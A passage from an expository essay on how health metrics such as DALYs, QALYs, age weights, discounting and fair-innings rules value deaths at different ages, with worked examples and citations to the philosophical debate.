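But a standard table measures how far a death falls short of an ideal life, which can differ greatly from how long a rescued patient would live. In the invented hospital case, the four 80-year-olds would gain 24 years in total and the 30-year-old would gain 50. Under the WHO table, those rescues would count as about 50 years for the four and 60 for the 30-year-old. For this reason, economists who evaluate a particular treatment often use local life expectancy instead. That gives a better forecast, but rescues in places where people die young again count for less. A program that allocates resources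 between countries therefore has to decide whether poverty should reduce the value of a rescue, which a more accurate forecast of survival cannot settle.

### How researchers set disability weights

In the first DALY estimates, from 1993, a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six classes of disability, defined by how much each limited daily life. For the 1996 revision, small groups of health professionals set the weights using a method called the person trade-off. In one version, they compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a given condition.

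Suppose a participant thinks that one more year of life for 1,000 healthy people is worth as much as one more year for 2,500 blind people. A year lived with blindness then counts for 1,000/2,500, or 0.4, of a healthy year, which makes the disability weight 0.6. That was in fact the weight for blindness before the 2010 study. Several commentators called these questions unethical, and participants in a later European project refused to use them. (Whether any such weighting discriminates against disabled people is a separate dispute.)

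The 2010 study instead surveyed the public, including 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Each participant read descriptions of two people with different health problems, in at most 30 words each, and said which person was healthier. The more participants agreed, the further apart a statistical model placed the two conditions. These comparisons could not show how close a condition is to death, so the online survey also asked people to compare programmes that prevented deaths with programmes that prevented illness.

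The weights for some conditions changed enormously.

| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Severe intellectual disability | 0.82 | 0.126 |
| Moderate to profound hearing loss | 0.12–0.33 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The weights for heroin addiction and acute low back pain rose sharply. Some of the new values also look odd next to each other. Complete hearing loss (0.033) counted as slightly less serious than mild neck pain (0.040).

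Mathers and Stevens report that the health economist Erik Nord blamed the question "who is healthier?" for the low weights. People may consider blindness a great misfortune and still not think of a blind person as ill. The question would then produce low weights for lasting disabilities that do not involve sickness, and the table fits this pattern. Experts on vision loss instead thought the short descriptions did not convey what it is like to lose one's sight. Nord's explanation is probably incomplete. The loss of both arms, with treatment, received a weight of 0.044, while the loss of one arm, with treatment, received 0.13. The wording of the question was the same for both, so the descriptions or the statistical model must also have contributed.

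The researchers had deliberately changed the question. The earliest DALY estimates measured lost well-being, while the 2010 study was meant to measure only lost health. Answers were very similar across the countries surveyed, which suggests that people broadly agree on what "healthier" means. This agreement does not show that the resulting numbers are right for deciding whom to save. The WHO kept most of the new weights but revised several, including those for vision loss, hearing loss and intellectual disability.

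In the invented hospital case, two paralysed patients had 54 years to live between them. A health weight of 0.6 reduced these to 32.4 healthy years, so the patients ranked below the 30-year-old, who had 50. The 2010 disability weight for paraplegia with treatment was 0.047, equivalent to a health weight of 0.953. This would give the two patients 51.5 healthy years and rank them first. A designer could therefore reverse the decision by replacing one official set of weights with another, without any new information about the patients.

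Mixing the two measures is also risky. Some analysts convert a QALY weight into a disability weight by subtracting it from 1. Turner and colleagues caution against relying on this, because QALY weights reflect which lives people would prefer, while disability weights now reflect who people think is healthier. A Belgian comparison found that disability weights fall as QALY weights rise, but not in a straight line.

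### Why the DALY stopped discounting the future

Until 2010, the standard DALY also had a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a healthy year ten years from now counts for about 0.74 of a year today, and one 50 years from now for about 0.23. This makes the biggest difference to deaths in childhood, because most of the lost years are so far away. With the 1990 table for women, a newborn's death costs 82.4 years without discounting but between 30 and 31 with it. A death at 80 to 84 drops only from 7.6 years to 6.8. The exchange rate between the two therefore falls from about 11 deaths to four and a half. (Published DALYs from that period give about 33 years for a death in infancy, because they also included age weights, which the 2010 study dropped at the same time.)

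The main argument for discounting health is that economists also discount costs. Suppose a vaccination programme would cost the same and save the same number of lives whether it began this year or next. If planners discount the cost but not the lives, waiting a year makes the programme look like better value. The same is true every year after that, so it always looks better to wait. Turner and colleagues call this the Keeler–Cretin paradox and note that some economists doubt it matters much in practice.

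Critics replied that a year of health is not less important just because it comes later. The 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists consulted for the 2010 study advised against discounting. The case for dropping it was especially strong once the DALY was supposed to measure only how much health people lose, and not how much a society should care about losses at different times. The old method was also inconsistent. If someone fell ill at 30 and died at 50, it discounted the years of illness back to age 30 but the years lost to death only back to age 50.

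The WHO also dropped discounting from its own burden estimates. Economists still commonly discount health effects when they evaluate treatments, mostly at rates from 1.5% to 5%. In its 2021 guidance on cost-effectiveness, the WHO asks for two sets of results, one with health discounted at 3% and one without discounting. A program trained on published DALY figures could easily mix discounted and undiscounted years unless someone checks each source.

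### One price per death, or one per year

Governments that regulate pollution or road safety often put a price on preventing deaths. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $74 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $7.4 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $7.4 million the value of a statistical life. An agency that uses the same figure for everyone counts each death equally, whatever the person's age.

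The value of a statistical life-year assigns a dollar value to each year of life instead. If the people in the example have 40 years left on average, dividing $7.4 million by 40 gives $185,000 a year. At that rate, preventing a death is worth $1.85 million if the person has ten years left and $11.1 million if they have 60. Discounting future years would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

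Such differences proved controversial when the US Environmental Protection Agency analysed Clear Skies, a Bush administration plan to reduce pollution from power plants. One of the agency's calculations valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for those aged 70 and over. The 37% reduction came from British survey research on what people would pay for safety. The calculation treated someone of 70 the same as someone of 95, so it wasn't a true life-year calculation. The reduction substantially lowered the estimated benefit of cleaner air because many of the people who die from air pollution are old.

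Opponents called the reduction the "senior death discount". In May 2003, after protests from environmental groups and groups representing older people, the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would not use age-adjusted values in its decisions. The White House budget office also told agencies to stop using the 37% adjustment. It still encouraged them to report life-years alongside deaths, and argued that a year might be worth more to an older person than to a younger one. If so, using the same dollar value for every life-year would be as questionable as using the same value for every death.

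The agency's guidelines now recommend the same value for preventing anyone's death, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated for later years. But in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the agency stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The rule's monetary total therefore includes nothing for preventing deaths from either pollutant, at any age.

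## Why did the WHO weight years by age, and why did it stop?

An agency that multiplies life-years by one dollar figure values a year at 25 the same as a year at 70. The first DALYs, which the Global Burden of Disease study and the WHO used from the 1990s, instead weighted years by age, so a healthy year lost at 25 counted for more than twice as much as one lost at 5 or at 70. The study dropped the weights in its 2010 edition, and the WHO soon followed. They did so because of what they thought the DALY should measure, which doesn't settle whether someone deciding whom to treat should consider age.

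### The age-weight formula

Christopher Murray, one of the DALY's developers, explained the original method. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, valued time at different ages with an exponential function:

$$w(x)=C\,x\,e^{-\beta x}$$

Here *x* is age in years, *e* is about 2.718, and *C* and β are constants. The weight is zero at birth. Multiplying by *x* makes it rise with age, while the exponential term shrinks it by about 4% a year when β is 0.04. The weight rises at first because *x* grows by more than 4% a year. From age 5 to 6, for example, it grows by 20%. The two effects balance at age 1/β, which is 25, and after that the weight falls.

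The usual constants are β = 0.04 and *C* = 0.1658, from the 1996 revision of the DALY. (The 1994 version had a slightly smaller *C*.) They give these weights:

| Age | *C* × age | Exponential term | Age weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 4.145 | 0.368 | 1.52 |
| 70 | 11.606 | 0.061 | 0.71 |

Every year between about 8 and 55 counts for more than one year, and every year outside that range counts for less.

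Fox-Rushby (2002) explains in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* that the constant *C* is meant to keep the total number of DALYs the same with and without age weights. The weights were supposed to move the burden between ages without adding to it. But the right value of *C* depends on the ages at which people fall ill and die, so it should differ between countries and over time. The WHO used 0.1658 everywhere for convenience, so applying the weights could change a country's total.

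The other constant, β, controls the shape of the curve. Murray chose it partly by consulting public health experts in rounds, who could revise their answers after seeing the group's, and partly by informally polling an advisory board. He judged that only values between 0.03 and 0.04 gave a reasonable pattern. At 0.03, the most valuable year of life would be at age 33 instead of 25. He also found that the results depended much more on whether the weights were equal than on the exact value of β.

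Researchers usually include a parameter, *K*, in the formula, so that the weight becomes *KCxe*^(−βx) + (1 − *K*). Setting *K* to 1 applies the age weights in full, and setting it to 0 gives every year a weight of 1. *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* used *K* = 1 along with the other standard constants. A programmer who copied those settings into a medical program would also apply the age weights.

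Age weights would change the decision in the invented hospital case. The two paralysed 50-year-olds came first with 54 unweighted life-years between them, ahead of the 30-year-old with 50. With the standard age weights and no discounting, the 30-year-old has about 51 weighted years, the two 50-year-olds have about 45, and the four 80-year-olds drop from 24 to 12.

### Why a year in adulthood counted for more

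Murray explained in 1994 that years were weighted by age because the young and the elderly depend on adults. When a parent of small children is ill, the children suffer too, and so may a grandparent who needs care. A year of adult health therefore protects other people as well as the adult. Fox-Rushby quotes Murray's term for this, "welfare inter-dependence". Murray later also cited evidence that students and elderly people themselves thought it more important to be healthy at some ages than at others.

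Human capital theory, which values people by what they produce, could give a similar curve, because wages also rise in early adulthood and fall later. Fox-Rushby lists this theory as one of two justifications for age weights, but adds that the DALY's developers rejected it as a way to value age.

The two justifications have different consequences even where the curves look alike. Weights based on earnings would be higher for a banker than for a nurse, and higher for anyone in a rich country than for someone doing the same job in a poor one. They would be zero for someone who looked after three children without pay. Murray's principles for the DALY ruled this out by allowing only a person's age and sex to affect the count, so everyone aged 30 gets the same age weight, whatever they earn.

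But if the aim is to protect dependants, age identifies the people who support them only on average. A 30-year-old with no dependants gets a weight of about 1.5, while a 70-year-old who is bringing up orphaned grandchildren gets 0.71. Age weights therefore suit a worldwide estimate, where individual differences may cancel out, better than a program that chooses between two particular patients.

### The case against the weights

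The best-known critics were the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson. In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), they called the implications of age-weighting and discounting unacceptable. They held that every year of life has equal value, whatever the age of the person living it.

Anand and Hanson also objected that the DALY's supporters did not distinguish between measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources. Measuring burden requires knowing how much health people have lost. Allocating resources also requires knowing, for example, what a treatment can achieve and how badly off the patients already are. They argued that allocating resources to minimise total DALYs would be inequitable.

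Age weights can favour treating one patient over two with the same illness. Suppose a clinic can prevent a year-long illness in either one 25-year-old or two five-year-olds, and the disability weight is the same for all three. The children's age weights add up to 1.36 and the adult's is 1.52, so a program that minimised age-weighted DALYs would help the adult. It would also choose the adult over two 70-year-olds, whose age weights add up to 1.41.

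Fox-Rushby warns that the DALY might also count the same disadvantage twice. People may say they care less about being healthy at 80 because they expect to be disabled by then. The disability weight already counts that loss, so an age weight based on such answers would count it again. Other critics complained that nobody had tested the age weights on large populations, or that the age weights made the DALY harder to understand while barely changing which diseases ranked highest.

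Murray and a colleague, Arnab Acharya, defended the weights in 1997. They argued that age weights are not inherently unfair, because everyone can potentially live through every age. A child who is given less weight at five can be given more at 25, whereas a rule that favours women over men harms the same people all their lives. They added that the weights reflected legitimate social priorities.

This is a good answer to the claim that age weights resemble sexism or racism, but a weaker defence of this particular curve. Someone who dies at six never reaches the heavily weighted age of 25, and someone who was already 70 when the rule began was 25 too early to benefit from it. The argument that fairness over a whole life supports putting the young first is a separate one, and it does not produce a curve that starts at zero. The appeal to social priorities was also open to challenge, because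 studies of public attitudes did not all agree that the youngest and oldest should count for less, or by how much.

### Children's years and children's deaths

A baby's death still counts for a lot under age weighting, even though the first year of life has an average weight of only about 0.08. A baby who dies also loses the years from 8 to 55, which count for more than one year each and more than make up for the low weights at the start.

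With discounting at 3% a year, a newborn boy's death counts as 33.3 years of life lost with age weights and 30.3 without them. Jan Barendregt and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that the weights increased the years lost for deaths at every age from birth to 39, and reduced them only for deaths after that age.

The old formula gave children's deaths slightly more weight than discounting without age weights would have, but it gave their short illnesses much less. The loss from a short illness falls entirely at the age when the person has it, and a year of illness at age two had a weight of about 0.31, a fifth of the weight at 25. A developer who checked only how a program scored deaths would miss the lower weight on illness.

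### How the rule changed

Some researchers had stopped using age weights before the WHO did. The Disease Control Priorities Project, an international effort to compare the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, had used equal weights with 3% discounting by 2006. *Burden of disease in Thailand*, which compared 1999 with 2004, did the same on the ground that children and older people should not be valued less than adults.

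The Global Burden of Disease study began its own review after receiving new funding in 2007. In July 2011 it consulted 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists about the value judgements in the DALY. The study then simplified the measure by counting a healthy year equally at every age and no longer discounting future years. It published the results in *The Lancet* in December 2012.

The WHO held informal consultations in late 2012 with its own programmes, outside collaborators and expert advisers, and adopted the study's simpler DALY. It declined to endorse the study's results, some of which differed substantially from estimates by the WHO and other United Nations agencies. In 2013 it published its own regional figures using the new method.

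Mathers and Stevens, who documented the WHO's decision, explain it by a change in what the DALY was for. Once researchers defined it as a measure of lost health alone, rather than wider social welfare, they found age weights difficult to justify. A 30-year-old parent and a 70-year-old living alone who have the same illness for the same length of time lose the same amount of health. The parent's illness may cause more hardship for other people. Murray's original argument was about such effects, but they are not part of the parent's health.

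The new definition therefore made his argument irrelevant to the DALY without refuting it. Someone could accept the WHO's decision and still think that a health service should give priority to parents, or to children, or to nobody. Anand and Hanson, whose criticism is among the objections that Mathers and Stevens cite, distinguished measuring burden from allocating resources, and the redefined DALY fits that distinction. A program told to minimise DALYs uses this measure of burden to allocate resources, even though researchers removed its judgement about social priorities without adding another.

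### What happened to each death

The WHO removed the age weights, removed discounting, and adopted a longer standard life expectancy at the same time. The 2013 paper gives the years lost for a male death under the old standard, under the old life table without weights or discounting, and under the new standard. These figures don't separate the effect of removing age weights from the effect of removing discounting, so the second column of figures below applies 3% discounting, without age weights, to the old life table.

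| Age at death (male) | Old standard | Without age weights | Also without discounting | With the longer life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 33.3 | 30.3 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
| 20–24 | 33.8 | 27.5 | 58.0 | 69.6 |
| 70–74 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 20.8 |

Removing the age weights reduced the loss counted for a newborn's death by about three years and for the death of a man in his early twenties by about six. It added more than four years for a man in his early seventies, because all his remaining years had carried low weights.

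Ending discounting had a far larger effect on the young. It added nearly 50 years for the newborn, 30 for the man in his twenties and only two for the man in his seventies. (The sizes depend somewhat on the order of the steps. If discounting goes first, the newborn's figure rises to about 86 and then falls to 80 when the age weights go.)

The longer life table added 12 years for the newborn, a 15% increase, and nine years for the man in his early seventies, a 75% increase. Part of the increase for men came from using one table for both sexes.

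These steps moved the exchange rate between lives in different directions. Under the old standard, a newborn's death counted the same as 5.8 deaths at ages 70 to 74. Removing the age weights lowers that figure to 3, removing discounting as well raises it to 6.7, and using the longer life table brings it down to 4.4. Ending age weights therefore helped older people much more than the overall change from 5.8 to 4.4 suggests, because ending discounting had the opposite effect.

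Newborn deaths also came to count for more relative to the deaths of young adults. The old standard counted the two almost equally, and among males it assigned the most years lost per death, 37.3, to boys aged 10 to 14. Now a newborn's death counts for 1.3 times as much as a death at 20 to 24, and no age group's deaths count for more.

The WHO now gives every year of life a weight of 1, but it still counts deaths at different ages unequally. A death at birth counts as 92 lost years, and one in the early seventies counts as 21. Nobody chose that ratio directly or consulted the public about it. It follows from the life table and the decision to count years. A developer who wants to treat deaths equally would need a different objective, because setting every age weight to 1 only treats years equally.

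### Which ages gained and lost

The total for each age group is what matters for a health budget, and it depends on how many people in the group die and how much each death counts. Mathers and Stevens applied the different standards to the world's deaths in 2011. The percentages are shares of YLL.

| Standard | Ages 0–14 | Ages 15–49 | Ages 50–69 | Ages 70 and over | Total YLL, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
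| Old standard | 38% | 31% | 20% | 11% | 765 |
| Old life table, no weights or discounting | 42% | 27% | 19% | 12% | 1,567 |
| 2010 study | 39% | 26% | 20% | 14% | 1,775 |
| WHO, 2013 | 37% | 26% | 21% | 16% | 2,016 |

The share for people aged 15 to 49 fell the most, from 31% to 26%. A fall is expected when a rule that favoured young adults ends, but ending discounting also contributed by raising the totals for children. The share for people aged 70 and over rose from 11% to 16%, mostly because of the longer life tables.

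Mathers and Stevens say that ending age weights and discounting raised the relative share of both younger and older ages. This matches the second row of the table, where the share of YLL among children under 15 rises by four points. Including the longer life table then lowers their share by five points, leaving it slightly smaller than under the old standard. Their total YLL still more than doubled.

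The share for people aged 70 and over hardly moved at first because the two changes largely offset each other. Age weights had reduced the importance of deaths in old age, while discounting had reduced the importance of deaths in childhood much more than that of deaths in old age. In estimates for low- and middle-income countries in 2001, adding age weights to discounting lowered the share of all DALYs among people aged 60 and over from 21% to 13%.

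One complaint was that the weights made little difference to the ranking of diseases. In those estimates, adding the weights moved HIV/AIDS and road accidents up the list and heart disease and stroke down, but the list as a whole remained similar. The weights probably did not matter much for identifying the world's biggest health problems, but a drop from 21% to 13% is large for someone dividing a budget between age groups.

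The total also rose from 765 million years to just over 2 billion, with no additional deaths. A program trained on both the older and newer figures could wrongly treat this increase as a worsening of the world's health. Mathers and Stevens warned that the 2013 estimates were not directly comparable with the WHO's earlier ones. WHO's *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024) gives a similar warning about its own figures, because of later changes in data and methods.

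### Should a newborn's death count in full?

Some researchers thought the simplified DALY gave too much weight to deaths at the very start of life. The economist Dean Jamison and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2006, partly to include stillbirths. The DALY counts no loss before a live birth, so a baby who dies an hour after birth adds 92 years to the total, while one who dies an hour before birth adds nothing.

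Simply including stillbirths would move this jump to an earlier point in pregnancy, and someone would still have to say where. Jamison and colleagues suggested that a fetus or infant acquires "life potential" gradually. A death would count for only part of the standard loss until the child had acquired the full amount:

$$\text{years lost at age }a=s(a)\times L(a)$$

*L(a)* is the standard number of years lost to a death at age *a*, and *s(a)* is the share of life potential acquired by that age, which rises from 0 during pregnancy to 1 in childhood. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is 0.1 shortly before birth and 0.25 shortly after. With the WHO's 2013 table, a late stillbirth would then count for about 9 years and a newborn's death for about 23, both much less than the 70 years for a death at age 20 to 24.

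Life potential is a kind of age weight, but Murray's formula weights each year by the age at which someone would have lived it, so a newborn who dies loses highly weighted adult years. Life potential instead reduces the whole loss, including those adult years, based on the age at death. It doesn't apply to illness, so a sick one-year-old's lost health would still count in full.

There was some support for giving deaths in infancy less weight. One criticism of the original DALY was that it counted a newborn and a 20-year-old about equally, when data on attitudes suggested that people gave the 20-year-old four times as much weight. Matching that ratio with the WHO's 2013 table would mean treating a newborn as having acquired about 19% of full life potential. Weighting every year equally moved the DALY further from those attitudes, because a newborn now counts for more than a 20-year-old.

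Murray and colleagues replied in 2012 that such considerations belong in social priorities, not in the basic measure of health. The WHO dropped the age weights for the same reason. If the DALY records only lost health, the people who use the figures have to decide how much of a stake an infant has in its future.

Even with life potential left out, the DALY gives a death just before birth a value of zero and a death just after it the highest value of all. A program that scheduled care in a maternity hospital by minimising DALYs would count no benefit from preventing a stillbirth, even if the child then lived to 90. The WHO's table has no row for stillbirths, so the program's designers would have to choose a value for them.

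## Should a young person's death count for more?

To put a value on a death at any age, including a stillbirth, designers need a view of what makes one death worse than another. Some philosophers count every death the same. Others count the years of life a death takes away, which usually makes it worse to die young. Designers could also consider how much life someone has already had, which can favour a young patient even when an older one would gain more from treatment.

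### Each life counts once

In his 1987 article, Harris imagines seven patients who will die without treatment. Six would gain one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of the others'. Treating George yields more years for less money than treating the other six, so an objective of maximising QALYs would favour treating him.

Harris thinks this choice gives no value to the lives of six people. In his view, a life matters mainly to the person living it, and all seven want to go on living. He writes, "Each life counts for one and that is why more count for more." On this view, a death has the same weight at 5, 25 or 85. If a hospital can save only one of two patients, it should choose without favoring either, for example by drawing lots.

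Harris (1985) had already defended this view at greater length in *The Value of Life*. He argues that everyone who wants to live stands to lose the same thing, "the rest of our lives", and that hardly anyone knows how long that will be. Someone with six months left may value them as much as another person values forty years. Harris also imagines a fire in a lecture theatre where rescuers have time to save only some of the students, who are aged 17 to 55. He thinks it would be wrong to save the youngest first.

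Chappell replies with a case of his own. A hospital has enough of a rare drug to save either Alice, who would live another 20 years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live another five years each. Harris would save Brian and Cody, but Chappell would save Alice because she stands to lose more than the two men combined.

Chappell agrees with Harris that all three people matter equally, but thinks Harris confuses how much a person matters with how much a treatment would do for them. Harris himself quotes an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which one child is dying of a disease that merely makes another child uncomfortable. A parent who flipped a coin for the last dose of medicine would not be showing equal concern. Chappell applies the same reasoning to two fatal illnesses. If saving someone only ever postpones their death, postponing it by 20 years is a bigger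 benefit than postponing it by five, and equal concern requires taking that into account.

Chappell also denies that the number of people helped matters in itself. Suppose a hospital could give nine very elderly patients one more year each, or give one young adult ten more years. Choosing the nine would add less life in total and give it to people who have already lived longer.

He does not think every year is worth the same, though. The years between late adolescence and early retirement probably matter most, because people use them to raise families and pursue careers. Some goals also take several years to achieve, so five more years for each of six people may be better than six more years for each of five. A few months can be unusually valuable to someone who has had no warning of death and needs to settle their affairs. All of this affects how much a period of life is worth to a patient,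 so it gives no reason to prefer helping more people for its own sake.

Harris found some cases difficult for his own view. Suppose the same money could buy a drug that gives 120,000 cancer patients one more month each, or a drug that gives 1,000 patients ten more years each. Counting lives favours the first drug by 120 to 1, yet most people would probably choose the second. Counting years doesn't explain that preference, because both drugs add 10,000 years in total, and the first would add more if it treated 121,000 patients. Chappell's point that people can do little with a very short extension explains the preference better.

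Chappell seems right that equal concern does not make all postponements of death equal. But Harris is still right that the length of time gained is an imperfect guide to what that time means to the patient.

### A fair innings

Harris allowed one exception to counting every life the same. The fair-innings argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, holds that everyone is owed a reasonable span of life, which Harris takes to be 70 years. Everyone below that age has an equal claim to be saved. Any years beyond it are a bonus, which a person may have to give up if that is the only way for someone else to reach 70.

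Someone who dies at 30 and someone who dies at 80 both lose a life they wanted to continue, but the 30-year-old also misses out on a normal lifespan. Harris meant this difference to decide only cases where nobody can save both, and he hoped such cases would be rare.

The fair-innings argument usually favours the young, as counting years does, but for a different reason. Harris discusses figures from Denmark, where deaths between the ages of 1 and 70 take away 264,000 years of life annually, assuming everyone would otherwise have lived to 70. If the country had 270,000 people in their seventies, a treatment that gave each of them one more year would add more life than preventing those deaths. A program that maximised years would therefore give priority to the people in their seventies. The fair-innings argument would treat their extra year as a bonus and give priority to the younger people.

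In *QALYs and ageism*, Tsuchiya (2000) compares several theories by working out which of two patients should be saved under each one. The table does the same with invented patients, who would all die at once without treatment and return to full health with it. The last row is Lockwood's view that the younger person should have priority, without any fixed threshold.

| Rule | Aged 30 and 45, gaining 10 years each | Aged 65 and 80, gaining 6 and 9 years | Aged 75 and 85, gaining 6 and 9 years |
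|---|---|---|---|
| Each life counts once | Draw lots | Draw lots | Draw lots |
| Most years | Tie | The 80-year-old | The 85-year-old |
| Fair innings of 70 | Draw lots | The 65-year-old | Draw lots |
| Younger first | The 30-year-old | The 65-year-old | The 75-year-old |

A threshold at 70 affects priority only when the patients are on opposite sides of it. It doesn't favor a 75-year-old over an 85-year-old, or a 30-year-old over a 45-year-old.

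In 1987 the health economist Alan Williams replied to Harris that a given improvement in health is worth the same whoever receives it. His *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) proposed replacing the threshold with a sliding scale, on which an improvement counts for more the further the person falls short of a fair innings. Williams measured the innings in QALYs instead of years, because someone who has spent decades in pain has had less of a fair innings than a healthy person of the same age.

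To set the fair innings, Williams considered how much health people would give up for equality. Some people now get many more QALYs over a lifetime than others. A public that dislikes this inequality would accept a lower average if everyone got the same amount. The fair innings is the equal lifetime total that the public would consider as good as the present unequal distribution.

Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, reports that Williams put the figure at 61 QALYs for British men. It also gives the formula for the weight on each QALY gained:

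$$w=\left(\frac{\text{fair innings}}{\text{expected lifetime QALYs}}\right)^{1+r}$$

Here *r* measures how much people dislike inequality. Expected lifetime QALYs include those a person has already had, and they rise with age because anyone who reaches 80 has avoided dying earlier. The next table uses Williams's figures for the higher social classes, with two values of *r* chosen for illustration.

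| Age | Expected lifetime QALYs | Weight if *r* = 0 | Weight if *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.8 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 66.5 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 67.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 73.9 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

A QALY at age 80 counts for about nine-tenths as much as one at age 20 when *r* is 0, but less than three-fifths as much when *r* is 4.

These weights assume that people have normal prospects for their age, but a patient who is about to die does not. As Tsuchiya points out, a young patient gets a weight above 1 because she will miss her fair innings without treatment. A 20-year-old who has always been healthy has had about 20 QALYs, so her weight is 61/20, or about 3, even when *r* is 0. An 80-year-old who has had 70 QALYs gets 0.87. A designer who applied the formula to each patient's own prospects, instead of using population averages, would therefore give the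 young a very large advantage rather than a slight one.

The value of *r* can also determine who gets treated. If the patients aged 65 and 80 have both been fully healthy until now, the 80-year-old, who would gain three years more, comes first when *r* is below about 0.95, and the 65-year-old comes first when it is higher.

### Planning for a whole life

Williams still compared different people, some of whom have had more life than others. Daniels, in *Justice between Age Groups*, instead considers how a prudent person would set aside resources for each stage of a single life. In this framing, the young and the old no longer compete, because they are the same person at different times.

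Tsuchiya explains how this leads to priority for the young. Each person has a fixed, fair share of health care to spread over a lifetime. Most people's plans need a life of roughly normal length, so a prudent person would first use their share to improve their chances of reaching a normal old age. If that left too little for everything else, they would give up life-extending treatment beyond that age but still want relief from pain and disability.

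Deaths before the end of a normal lifespan would then have priority, and the objective would give no credit for postponing later ones. Tsuchiya describes how to combine this rule with QALYs. Suppose an 80-year-old is past the threshold and would live three more years without treatment. Treatment would make those years healthier and add another two. The objective would count the better health in the first three years but not the two extra years. It would also not count years added beyond the threshold for a 50-year-old, so the rule depends on when the added years would come, not on the patient's current age.

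The philosopher Daniel Callahan reached a similar rule for other reasons. He argued that medicine can always delay death a little longer, at growing expense, and that a longer life is not necessarily a better one. He therefore wanted to limit life-extending care after a person's late seventies or early eighties, and he left the exact age open to public debate.

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) proposes a "complete lives" system, which favours younger people who have not yet lived a complete life. Priority is highest between the ages of about 15 and 40, and lower for infants and the old. Priority also depends on how long patients are likely to survive and how many the treatment can save. Lotteries decide between people with similar claims, and in some public health emergencies, people who are essential to the response can go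 first.

An adolescent gets priority over an infant because death would waste the years that parents, teachers and the adolescent have already invested in a life that is only beginning to take shape. The resulting curve of priority by age looks a little like the WHO's former age weights, but it ranks patients by their current age, so the highly ranked years ahead of an infant don't raise its priority.

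Taken literally, the argument from investment implies that a teenager with an expensive education should rank above one who has never been to school. Using age alone avoids this problem, but age is only a rough stand-in for the investment that was supposed to justify the priority.

### What does someone lose by dying?

The low priority for infants can also rest on how bad death is for them. Most attempts to count lost years assume the deprivation account, on which death is bad because of the good life it takes away:

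$$\text{loss}=\text{wellbeing per year}\times\text{years lost}$$

If expected wellbeing is the same for everyone, death is worst at the very beginning of life, and the loss shrinks with age. Like the DALY, the account still needs a point at which death starts to count.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposed a different view, the time-relative interest account. It considers how strongly a person is connected to their own future by memories, plans and character. A newborn has a long future but almost no psychological connection to it, so losing it harms the newborn less than it would harm an older child. The formula gains one term:

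$$\text{loss}=\text{wellbeing per year}\times\text{years lost}\times c(a)$$

Here *c(a)* is the strength of the connection at age *a*, from 0 to 1. This has the same form as the "life potential" that Jamison and colleagues proposed for the DALY. In *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) try simple versions in which the connection grows steadily until the age of 5, 15 or 25. The death of a five-year-old who would have lived another 65 years then counts as a loss of 65, 21 or 12 years. McMahan's view and the deprivation account agree once someone has reached full connection, so both give a 30-year-old the same priority over an 80-year-old.

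One objection to McMahan concerns a pregnant woman who could take a drug that would treat her illness but cause serious birth defects. If a fetus has only a weak interest in its future, she seems to do little wrong by taking it, but most people would disagree. Chappell leaves the question of infants open. He suggests that anyone who would save a ten-year-old before a newborn should reject the assumption that the newborn loses more, and can still accept that treatment should go where it helps most.

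Plant and his co-authors work for the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. They compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with StrongMinds, which treats depression through group therapy, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. They measured benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale for one year.

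One analysis assumes that bednets prevent one death for every $3,000 spent, and that the average person saved is 20, would live to 70 and has a life satisfaction of 4.95. If a life satisfaction of 0 is neither good nor bad, preventing the death gains 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs, which is about 83 per $1,000. Less grief and higher incomes bring the total to about 90 per $1,000, more than the 77 for StrongMinds and 8 for GiveDirectly.

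Under the time-relative interest account, StrongMinds comes first in every version Plant and colleagues tested, by a factor of 1.1 to 12.5. Switching to this account matters so much because 58% of people who die of malaria are under five. Plant and colleagues also consider the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus's view that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, because by then nobody is left to be harmed. On that view, only the effects on grief and income count, and bednets score about 7, slightly below cash transfers.

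The scores depend even more on the "neutral point", the level of life satisfaction at which being alive is neither good nor bad. Raising it from 0 to 5 reduces the score for bednets on the deprivation account from about 90 to about 6, because an average life satisfaction of 4.95 is then slightly worse than neutral. The institute has since updated many of these estimates, including the one for StrongMinds, so the comparison is a poor guide to where to donate today. It does show that the ranking of two charities can depend on a philosophical view about infants that no medical trial could test.

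### Is priority for the young unfair?

Harris thought that choosing patients by life expectancy was as unjustified as choosing them by race or sex. John Grimley Evans, a professor of geriatric medicine, raised a similar objection against Williams. According to HSJ, a magazine about the British health service, he argued that it is unethical to deny people care because of their age.

Chappell answers that helping the person who would gain most does not treat anyone else as less important. The same rule would favour an 80-year-old who stood to gain more than a 65-year-old. This is a good defence of counting years, but it does not support the fair-innings argument, which favours saving the 65-year-old even if the 80-year-old would gain three years more. Anyone who accepts that result has to show that age matters in itself.

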